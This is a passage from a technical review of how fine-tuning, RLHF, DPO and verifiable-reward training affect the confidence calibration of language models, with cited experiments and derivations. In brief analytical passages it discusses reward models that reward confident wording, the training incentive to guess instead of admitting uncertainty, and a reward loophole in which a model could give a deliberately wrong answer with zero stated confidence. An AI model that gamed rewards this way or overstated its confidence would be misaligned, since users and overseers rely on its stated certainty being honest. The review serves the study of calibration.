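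Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B and found that the developer's full post-training raised ECE by 0.05 before the template was applied. Supervised tuning alone raised it by the same amount here. The tests and languages differ, so the comparison is loose, but supervised tuning could plausibly account for an increase of that size. There is no comparable result for the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, where ECE rose much more.

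Smoothing brought ECE most of the way back to the base model's level, or below it, with almost no loss of accuracy. This supports the idea that the push towards 100% causes the inflation. However, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) identifies settings in which smoothing hardly helps, and links this to the model's internal width and vocabulary size.

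### Confidence that rises whatever the answer

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracks how confidence changes from epoch to epoch in six models fine-tuned on English-to-Afrikaans translation, SQuAD reading questions or GSM8K. The models ranged from small, older ones such as BART to Qwen 2.5 14B. The average token probability drifted upwards over the epochs, often without any improvement in the answer. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, about half of the test questions ended up with higher confidence and a worse answer than after the first epoch. On SQuAD and GSM8K, confidence was also slightly higher for questions that resembled the training examples.

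Confidence can rise overall without worsening the ranking of answers by confidence, and the paper measures this ranking rather than ECE. Its metric is 1 if rejecting the least confident answers first removes the worst answers first, and 0 if the order is no better than random. Using twelve confidence scores for each model and task gives 216 combinations. The ranking got worse in 112 and better in 104, so the paper concludes that the direction of the change is unpredictable.

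That near-even split seems to be partly an artefact. One of the twelve scores is token entropy, which goes up when a model is less sure. In all 18 combinations of model and task, the changes for entropy and token probability are almost equal in size and opposite in sign (for BART on SQuAD, −0.638 and +0.626). The same shift apparently counts as an improvement under one score and a decline under the other.

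The results are clearer for token probability alone. After tuning, it was better at ranking good answers above bad ones in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task: all six models on SQuAD, five of six in translation, and two of six on GSM8K. Some of that improvement arose because, before tuning, the models often continued the text instead of attempting the task. Still, tuning can improve this ranking while inflating the model's confidence in all its answers.

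### Facts that are new to the model

Reference answers sometimes contain facts the model did not learn in pretraining. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tuned a model on known and unknown facts together and tested it on held-out questions. In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and held-out accuracy peaked at 93%. Then it began to learn the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points. Without the unknown facts in the training data, held-out accuracy stayed stable, so the drop came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

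One possible mechanism is that the new answers leak into other contexts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that names learned this way become more probable even after unrelated prompts. It proposes adding a small number of known facts late in training. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares two other remedies: replacing the reference answers with the base model's own, and filtering out claims the model is uncertain about.

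These experiments measured accuracy and false statements, not calibration. But a model whose accuracy falls by 15 points becomes overconfident unless its confidence also falls, and training pushes it to assign high probability to the new answers. Most instruction datasets don't separate known facts from unknown ones, so this effect may contribute to the inflated confidence seen after ordinary tuning.

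### When tuning inflates confidence and when it does not

Supervised tuning can also improve calibration. Xie and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which was already overconfident, and tuned it on examples from seven tasks. On those tasks, its average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034, AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879, and accuracy rose from 78% to 82%. With the same training data, DPO reduced ECE only to 0.117, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, only to 0.135.

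Tuning moved most individual confidences away from the extremes. Before tuning, 25% of the trivia questions had a confidence below 0.1 and 31% had one below 0.9, so only 6% lay in between. Afterwards the shares were 1.6% and 83.5%, which put about 82% in between. This is close to a best case, because the training data included the question used to measure confidence, "Is this answer correct?" However, *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result from supervised training on the final decision alone. ECE fell to about 7% on commonsense questions and 4% on content moderation, and the benefit extended to data unlike the training set.

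A base model can be worse calibrated than its instruct version when the prompt format is unfamiliar. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of base and instruct models on sorting users' requests into categories, with no examples in the prompt. The instruct model had a higher ECE in five pairs and a lower one in three, including Qwen2.5-7B, where it was 0.066 against the base model's 0.173. Base models often need examples in the prompt to show good calibration, so their higher ECE in those three pairs is probably due more to the prompt than to lost knowledge.

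Tuning can flatten a model's probabilities. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) tuned seven models on 4,800 four-option Arabic reading questions and tested them in six other languages. Qwen3-4B-Instruct became less decisive. The entropy of its answers rose by 0.42 bits, out of a maximum of 2, while its accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which had handled the format badly before tuning, became more decisive, and its accuracy rose from 45% to 79%.

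Haj Ahmed and colleagues interpret this as interference with a model that was already well calibrated, but they did not compute ECE, and their Amharic results suggest otherwise. The average margin between the model's first and second choices in Amharic fell by 0.43, so it was at least 0.43 before tuning. With four options, a margin of $m$ implies a top probability of at least $(1 + 3m)/4$, which is 0.57 here. The model answered 37% of the Amharic questions correctly, so it had been overconfident by at least 20 points and its probabilities needed some flattening.

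The starting model therefore matters as much as the training. Training is most likely to inflate confidence when the model starts out calibrated and the developer retrains all its weights for several epochs on a small, uniform dataset, especially one full of facts the model doesn't know. Small models seem more vulnerable than large ones. Calibration is more likely to improve when the model starts out overconfident and the training examples closely resemble the questions it will face. Both conditions often hold when someone adapts a released chat model to a single classification task, so the adapted model may be better calibrated on that task than the original.

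## What reinforcement learning from human feedback changes

In pretraining and instruction tuning, the log loss penalises a model for giving 90% probability to a wrong answer. RLHF replaces that loss with a reward for the text the model produces, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the model's probabilities match how often it is right. A model can therefore become much more confident without becoming more accurate. Theory explains this effect well, but how much RLHF adds to the overconfidence already caused by instruction tuning is less clear.

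### Why the reward sharpens the probabilities

RLHF usually maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is the starting model's probability for it, and $r(y)$ is the reward. The KL term is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained model's responses, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Since $r(y) = \beta \ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the objective is equal to

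$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It multiplies each response's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. DPO has the same optimum, as *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) notes.

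Suppose a question has two possible answers, to which the starting model assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The reward for the first is higher by 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The odds of the first answer rise from 1.5 to $1.5 \times e^{2} \approx 11.1$, which raises its probability to 0.92. If the starting model was calibrated, the new one is overconfident by 32 percentage points, although training added no knowledge.

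Reward models usually assume that a rater prefers one answer to another with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta r})$, so a small reward gap of 0.2 means that 55% of raters prefer the first answer. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training multiplies the model's odds of giving that answer by the raters' odds raised to the tenth power. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a 51% majority. Without any penalty, the best policy always gives the majority's answer. With $\beta$ at 0.01 and equal starting probabilities, it would give that answer 98% of the time.

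The optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies prior odds by the strength of new evidence. A factor of 7.4 would be justified if the reward model picked the correct answer in 88% of such pairs, whichever answer the starting model favoured. Accuracy would then rise along with confidence. But a preference shared by 55% of raters is unlikely to be evidence of correctness that strong.

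The penalty doesn't prevent this. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) derives a limit on how far the optimum can move, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \Delta r/\beta$, where $\Delta r$ is now the gain in average reward. It argues that preference training therefore changes how a model accesses its knowledge but leaves most of the knowledge in place. In the example, a KL divergence of only 0.26 is enough to raise confidence from 60% to 92%.

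Sharpening changes probabilities most where the starting model is unsure. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that the shift between two kinds of answer scales with the product of their starting probabilities, which is close to zero when the model is nearly certain. The reward gap in the example would raise an answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but only from 0.99 to 0.999. Calibration should therefore worsen most on benchmarks with many questions that are hard for the starting model.

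### When one temperature can undo it

Temperature is a number $T$ that divides the model's scores before they become probabilities. This is the same as raising every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling, so a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. Changing the temperature never changes which answer is most probable.

Suppose the reward rises with the starting model's log-probability, so that $r(y) = a \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + b$, where $a$ is the same for all questions. Then

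$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + a/\beta}$$

This is the starting model at a temperature below 1, and setting $T = 1 + a/\beta$ restores the original probabilities exactly. In the example, $a = 0.2/\ln 1.5 \approx 0.49$, so a temperature of 5.9 brings the probability from 0.92 back to 0.60. This relation between reward and probability is somewhat plausible, because raters tend to like fluent, typical answers, which are also the likely ones.

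A single temperature fails when the relation between the reward and the original probabilities differs between questions. Another question might have two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the reward is equal for both, training leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature of 5.9 then lowers the 0.60 to 0.52. If the reward instead favours the less likely answer by 0.2, training raises that answer to 0.83. The same temperature lowers it to 0.57, although it is right only 40% of the time, and no temperature can make the other answer the more likely one again. If a single temperature works across varied questions, this is therefore evidence that training mostly sharpened the probabilities.

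### The early evidence

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models, with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Calibration improved with size and with examples in the prompt, but got worse when the last option became "none of the above".

In a brief side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested an RLHF model made from the same base models. Its calibration looked very poor, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed it on three different evaluations. Since the same temperature worked on all three, RLHF seems to have sharpened the model's probabilities fairly uniformly. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

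OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect widely known. On a subset of MMLU, ECE was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. These figures cover all four options of each question. If the model was overconfident in its chosen option and underconfident in the other three, an ECE of 0.074 corresponds to about 0.15 for the chosen answers alone, which is similar to the ECE of many later instruct models. On the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tested, the base and RLHF models did equally well on average. Both studies compare a base model with a finished one, so neither isolates the effect of RLHF.

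### What RLHF adds after instruction tuning

Zhu and colleagues found that RLHF did little further damage after instruction tuning, but Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*. They tested three versions of Llama 3.1 8B published by the Allen Institute for AI, each with one more stage of training than the last. The test used MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, and took the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. They also measured each version after correcting it with a single temperature.

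| Training so far | ECE | Brier score | ECE, corrected | Brier score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.149 | 0.237 | 0.046 | 0.213 |
| Instruction tuning, DPO | 0.251 | 0.282 | 0.054 | 0.212 |
| Instruction tuning, DPO, RLVR | 0.252 | 0.282 | 0.060 | 0.212 |

DPO raised ECE by 0.10, about ten times the reported spread, and RLVR then changed almost nothing. Llama 3 8B, a base model one release older, had an ECE of 0.095 on the same dataset. By that loose comparison, DPO raised ECE about twice as much as instruction tuning did. In the Zephyr models tested by Nakkiran and colleagues, the large calibration error also appeared only after DPO.

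On these questions, DPO seems to have sharpened the model's probabilities and changed little else. After the temperature correction, which doesn't change accuracy, all three versions have almost the same Brier score, so the DPO model's flattened probabilities were about as informative as the instruction-tuned model's.

These results can be consistent with those of Zhu and colleagues, who trained only a small LoRA adapter, because the amount of sharpening depends on the reward gap, on $\beta$ and on how close training gets to the optimum. DPO may also go past the formula's optimum. Each pair in a preference dataset usually has a single label, so DPO's loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, even if only 55% of raters would have agreed with the label.

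Both series of checkpoints used DPO, though, and neither isolates the effect of RLHF with a separate reward model. It is reasonable to expect similar sharpening from that method, because it has the same optimum as DPO, but there is less direct evidence for it.

Studies disagree about whether post-training worsens calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found lower ECE and higher AUROC in post-trained Qwen3 models than in their base versions, at all sizes and with all three of its methods for estimating confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite in the same model family. Differences in measurement probably explain much of the conflict, since base models can look badly calibrated when they reason or when the prompt format is unfamiliar.

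### Setting the temperature from the base model

Fitting a temperature normally requires questions with known answers. The correction in the table, which Luo and colleagues call disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), instead uses the base model as a guide to how confident the tuned model should be. It sets the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's, using only questions on which both models give the same answer.

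The restriction matters because the base model's confidence applies to its own answer. Suppose the base model gives 0.6 to B and 0.2 to C, and the tuned model chooses C. Matching their confidence in C would mean lowering the tuned model's to 0.2. But temperature scaling cannot lower the top choice's probability below 0.25 when there are four options, so the fit keeps raising the temperature without limit. Including all such disagreements in the fit made the tuned models underconfident.

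DACA reduced the average ECE on MMLU by between 0.05 and 0.15, and did about as well as a temperature fitted with known answers:

| Model | ECE before | ECE with DACA | ECE with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B Instruct | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Yi 1.5 34B Chat | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

The base model can be unrelated to the tuned model. With Gemma 3 12B as the guide, the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o on MedMCQA fell from 0.212 to 0.070.

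These results support the sharpening explanation, but less strongly than those of Kadavath and colleagues, because Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The remaining error is also hard to interpret because, with only about 100 to 400 test questions in most subjects, noise alone would noticeably raise the average ECE.

A follow-up, *SupportCal* (2026), found that adding back some of the disagreements improved calibration, although the benefit shrank as the share added back approached 100%. Its method had a lower average ECE than the agreement-only approach for nearly all the models it tested on MedMCQA and MathQA.

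### Reward models that favour confident wording

When a model states its confidence, the reward model scores that figure as part of the text. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how this could cause overconfidence. If the base model's confident-sounding answers tend to be correct, the reward model learns to reward a confident tone, and training then reinforces that tone as well as correctness.

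In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour answers that express high confidence. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a dataset that marks one answer in each pair as better, and added to each answer a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When they compared two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad.

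They then trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, in four ways. The first was ordinary PPO. The second added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so that the reward model's bias could affect the scores. PPO-M used the same prompts, but with a reward model retrained to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. PPO-C removed the stated confidence before scoring the answer, then adjusted the reward according to whether high confidence accompanied an above-average score. For Llama 3 8B answering directly on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the results were:

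| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| PPO with confidence requests | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

Ordinary PPO had mixed effects on calibration in Leng and colleagues' experiments, although they summarise it as harmful. For the Llama model, PPO lowered ECE on four of six datasets with direct answers and on five of six with reasoning. For Mistral with direct answers, it raised ECE on five of six, but by less than 0.02 each time.

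The Llama results mostly reflect higher accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, ordinary PPO raised the Llama model's mean stated confidence by 0.2 to 2.3 points on all six datasets with both kinds of prompt. On GSM8K with reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257, while stated confidence rose from about 98.5% to 99.6%. The instruction-tuned model's average stated confidence was already 86% to 99%, so it had little room to increase.

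The runs whose prompts asked for confidence are better evidence about the cause. With the biased reward model, the Llama model's stated confidence when answering directly rose to roughly 99% or 100% on every dataset, and AUROC fell to about 0.5, so the scores no longer helped to identify errors. Using a retrained reward model with the same prompts lowered ECE on all six datasets. The reward model's bias therefore inflates stated confidence when the training prompts ask for it.

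Removing the bias had much less effect on ranking. With PPO-M and PPO-C, the Llama model's AUROC for direct answers stayed between 0.49 and 0.61. The models mostly learned to state lower confidence, and did not become much better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. They scored 8.05 and 7.87 on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended dialogue, close to the 8.00 for ordinary PPO.

### Preference collapse and retraining on answers

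Preference collapse is the extreme case of sharpening, in which a model almost completely ignores a minority preference. Xiao and colleagues show that it can happen even with a perfect reward model, because the training objective causes it. They replace the usual penalty with a reward for varied responses, which makes the optimal probability of a response $y$ proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. An answer that 55% of raters prefer to its only alternative would then have a probability of 0.55. The change reduced the divergence between Llama 2 7B and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. However, a model that matches raters' preferences can still be miscalibrated, because most raters may prefer a wrong answer.

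Some of the same researchers took up calibration a year later. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that collapse carries over from preference pairs to multiple-choice questions, where a model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is correct. They tested four models on a mixture of MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA. They tried to repair them either with a temperature or by fine-tuning on 3,000 questions from the same mixture, using the log loss on the correct letter. The ECE values were:

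| Model | Before repair | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Fine-tuning also raised accuracy by one to four points, and the models did about as well as before on tests of preferred responses. It probably worked because it brings back a loss that favours calibration. Unlike a temperature, fine-tuning can correct different questions by different amounts, so its advantage suggests that the sharpening was not perfectly uniform. On ARC-Challenge, a science test outside the training mixture, fine-tuning was clearly better than a temperature for Olmo and Mistral, about equal for Llama and slightly worse for Vicuna.

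These results don't show that preference collapse caused the overconfidence. The researchers chose these four models because they were poorly calibrated, and they found that Meta's release of Llama 3.1 8B was calibrated fairly well. They also list Vicuna as an RLHF model, although its developers made it by supervised tuning on conversations users had shared. Vicuna's ECE of 0.142 is close to the instruction-tuned Llama checkpoint's 0.149, and the three models trained with DPO all have higher values, which fits the view that supervised tuning and preference tuning both contribute.

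Calibration is also easy to restore if accuracy doesn't matter. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model only to reduce calibration error, its ECE fell to nearly zero, but its accuracy fell to 25%, no better than guessing. Training only for accuracy, with a loss that also covered the question text, gave 90% accuracy but poor calibration.

### Mixing base and tuned weights

A developer with access to both models can average their weights. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, did this for Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, with a coefficient $\lambda$ that runs from 0 for the base model to 1 for the instruct model. No further training is necessary. For Gemma 3 12B they measured accuracy and ECE on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, along with IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and the hardest problems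 in the MATH dataset:

| $\lambda$ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| 0.2 | 43.9% | 0.125 | 26.6% | 26.6% |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.219 | 40.7% | 38.8% |
| 0.6 | 43.8% | 0.311 | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 0.8 | 42.1% | 0.395 | 67.1% | 52.9% |
| 1 (instruct) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 55.8% |

ECE rises steadily with the share of tuned weights, while accuracy on MMLU-Pro peaks at an intermediate share, above both original models. At $\lambda = 0.4$, accuracy is 4.5 points higher than the instruct model's and ECE is less than half as large. The steady rise in ECE is consistent with a gradual increase in confidence. Hu and colleagues found that on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' mean confidence rose from about 40% before post-training to over 90% after. But sharpening alone would leave accuracy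 unchanged, so the accuracy differences in the table show that post-training also changed which answers the model chose. These changes lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro and raised it on MATH.

The merged models beat both originals on accuracy and calibration on some benchmarks, but Hu and colleagues' description of them as superior does not hold for everything a chat model is used for. At $\lambda = 0.4$, the score for following instructions is little more than half of the instruct model's. Mixing in only a tenth of the base model lowers the safety score on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, from 86.4 to 58.2. The trade-off is better for calibration with Llama 3.1 8B. On GPQA, the merged model with $\lambda = 0.7$ has an accuracy of 33.0% and an ECE of 0.065, compared with 29.1% and 0.320 for the instruct model. Because the experiment uses released instruct models, merging undoes part of all their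 post-training, so the results cannot show that RLHF caused the damage.

### Sensitivity to the wording of the question

RLHF may also make confidence depend more on how a question is phrased. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared the 7B base and chat versions of Llama 2 on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For each question they sampled 12 answers and measured how much the answers varied in meaning, treating more variation as lower confidence. They either used one wording for all 12 samples or spread them over several paraphrases. They call the outcome calibration, but their measure is AUROC, so it concerns ranking:

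| Samples | TriviaQA: base | TriviaQA: chat | Natural Questions: base | Natural Questions: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, 12 samples | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| Six wordings, 2 samples each | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

Paraphrasing hardly helped the base model, but it closed about half of the gap between the chat model and the base model on both datasets. The chat model's answers also depended more on the wording. With two wordings of each TriviaQA question, the difference between wordings accounted for 38% of the variation in the chat model's answers and 34% in the base model's. If wording made no difference, the expected share would be about 17%.

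Cox and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to particular phrasings during post-training, but sharpening could produce much of the same result. They sampled both models at a temperature of 0.6, which makes an already sharpened model repeat itself even more. If all 12 answers to many questions are identical, those questions tie for the highest confidence, and AUROC falls because confidence cannot separate the right answers from the wrong ones among them. Paraphrases break some of the ties. Repeating the comparison with the chat model at a higher temperature would help separate the two explanations.

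## What reinforcement learning on checkable answers changes

RLVR rewards only answers that pass an automatic check, so a wrong answer earns nothing for sounding confident, whereas a reward model trained on human preferences can reward it. But the RLVR reward also doesn't depend on how confident the model was, so nothing in this training keeps confidence in line with accuracy. Researchers have tried to fix this by including confidence in the reward, which has worked in some experiments and failed in at least one.

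### A reward that ignores confidence

The RLVR reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p$, whatever confidence the model states. A model that is right 60% of the time averages 0.6 per question whether it states 60% or 99% confidence. "I don't know" gets no reward, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward.

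Benchmarks create the same incentive. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that declining to answer is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the model believes about the correct answer. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine used such grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

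$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. With $t$ at 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right loses a point on average. An evaluator could test a model at several thresholds without ever asking it for a probability. One of the researchers, Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describes the work as entirely theoretical.

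The right-or-wrong reward affects the probabilities of the answers themselves. Suppose that, on some type of question, the first of two answers is right 60% of the time and the second 40%. A calibrated model that gives them in those proportions earns an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 per question, but one that always gives the first earns 0.60. Training therefore pushes the first answer's probability towards 100%, and agreement among samples then overstates accuracy by as much as 40 points in this example. A penalty for moving away from the starting model would limit this, but some RLVR recipes leave it out.

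### Adding confidence to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to state a confidence $q$ after its answer and subtract the Brier score for that answer from the reward:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

They call this reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$, so the expected reward is

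$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36 if the model states 60% and 0.24 if it states 95%. An answer with a 40% chance has an expected reward of at most 0.16.

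The Brier term would not work alone, because a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%. Replacing the Brier term with log loss would cause a similar problem. At $q = p$, the expected reward would be $p$ minus the entropy of a coin with bias $p$, which is negative for $p$ between 0 and about 0.65. On questions in that range, the model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, for a reward of zero.

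Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two passages. They removed one or both of those passages from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets not used in training:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
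|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Adding accuracy and ECE again gives an estimate of mean stated confidence, which is about 93% for the base model and almost exactly 100% for the RLVR model, on HotpotQA and on the other datasets. RLVR lowered ECE on HotpotQA only because accuracy rose by 23 points. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose.

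The token probability of the RLVR model's final answer still helped separate correct answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.72, slightly better than that of RLCR's stated confidence. But it was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36, because the model gives an answer a probability near 100% once its written reasoning has settled on that answer.

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a percentage point. In a separate experiment on mathematics, its ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for RLVR, and their accuracy was nearly equal. RLCR also prompts the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty, but this explains little of the improvement. Giving the RLVR model the same prompt lowered its HotpotQA ECE only to 0.34, while the RLCR model still reached 0.09 without the analysis. RLCR's calibration transferred only partly to new datasets, where its ECE was still high at 0.21.

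### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

A reasoning model's confidence can be useful before it finishes an answer, for instance to decide which questions need a larger model. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three models from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. They trained the first by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's correct solutions, the second by reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, and the third by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and the larger model supplies target probabilities for each token.

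Li and colleagues measure confidence as the average of $-\ln p$ over the $k$ most probable next tokens. A higher value means a more concentrated distribution. For example, with $k = 2$, two tokens at 0.5 each give 0.69, while tokens at 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. This measure isn't a probability, so the results concern ranking, although the paper calls them calibration.

They used the signal in three ways. Before reasoning, they tested whether its value at the first token predicted that a majority vote over sampled solutions would be right. During reasoning, they stopped solutions whose recent confidence fell below a threshold. After reasoning, they took a majority vote among only the most confident tenth of the solutions. The figures for "before" and "after" are averages over four benchmarks, and those for "during" are accuracies on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition:

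| Model | Before: AUROC | During: all tokens | During: 30% of tokens | After: all solutions | After: most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | – | – | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 18.8% | 26.9% | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 21.6% | 22.9% | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 20.8% | 26.5% | 58.5% | 53.5% |

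Before reasoning, the distilled model's confidence was the best at ranking problems it would solve above those it would fail. The reinforcement-learning model's AUROC at this stage was 0.32, which means its confidence was mostly reversed, with higher values on problems it went on to fail. Li and colleagues describe this confidence only as weak. On MATH-500, the largest of the four benchmarks, the model's AUROC was 0.255. Reversing the order would give 0.745, slightly better than the distilled model's 0.734. A system that sent low-confidence questions to a larger model would therefore mostly send questions that the reinforcement-learning model could have solved itself.

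Stopping reasoning early helped the supervised fine-tuned model most consistently. Cutting its token budget to 30% raised its accuracy by 4.6 to 8.5 points on all four benchmarks. The reinforcement-learning model did better when stopped less early, and reached 25.1% on AIME 2024 with half the tokens.

Of the reasoning models, only the one trained with reinforcement learning clearly benefited from the confidence filter. Its confidence in right and wrong solutions was similar at first and diverged once it had settled on an approach. In the distilled model, confidence eventually became higher for wrong solutions than for right ones. Measuring confidence over only the last 40% of each solution, and keeping the 5% of solutions with the highest confidence, raised the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy further, to 63.5%. These gains are less certain than the averages suggest, because more than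 half of the 5.4-point gain in the table comes from AIME 2025, where the improvement is between three and four of 30 problems.

### When stated confidence does not move

A calibration reward doesn't always change the confidence a model states. Xi, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA with an RLCR-style reward (*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, 2026). In the longest run (437 steps), mean stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. ECE varied between 0.12 and 0.22, almost entirely because accuracy changed. The researchers had done little tuning of these runs, so the method may still work on this model.

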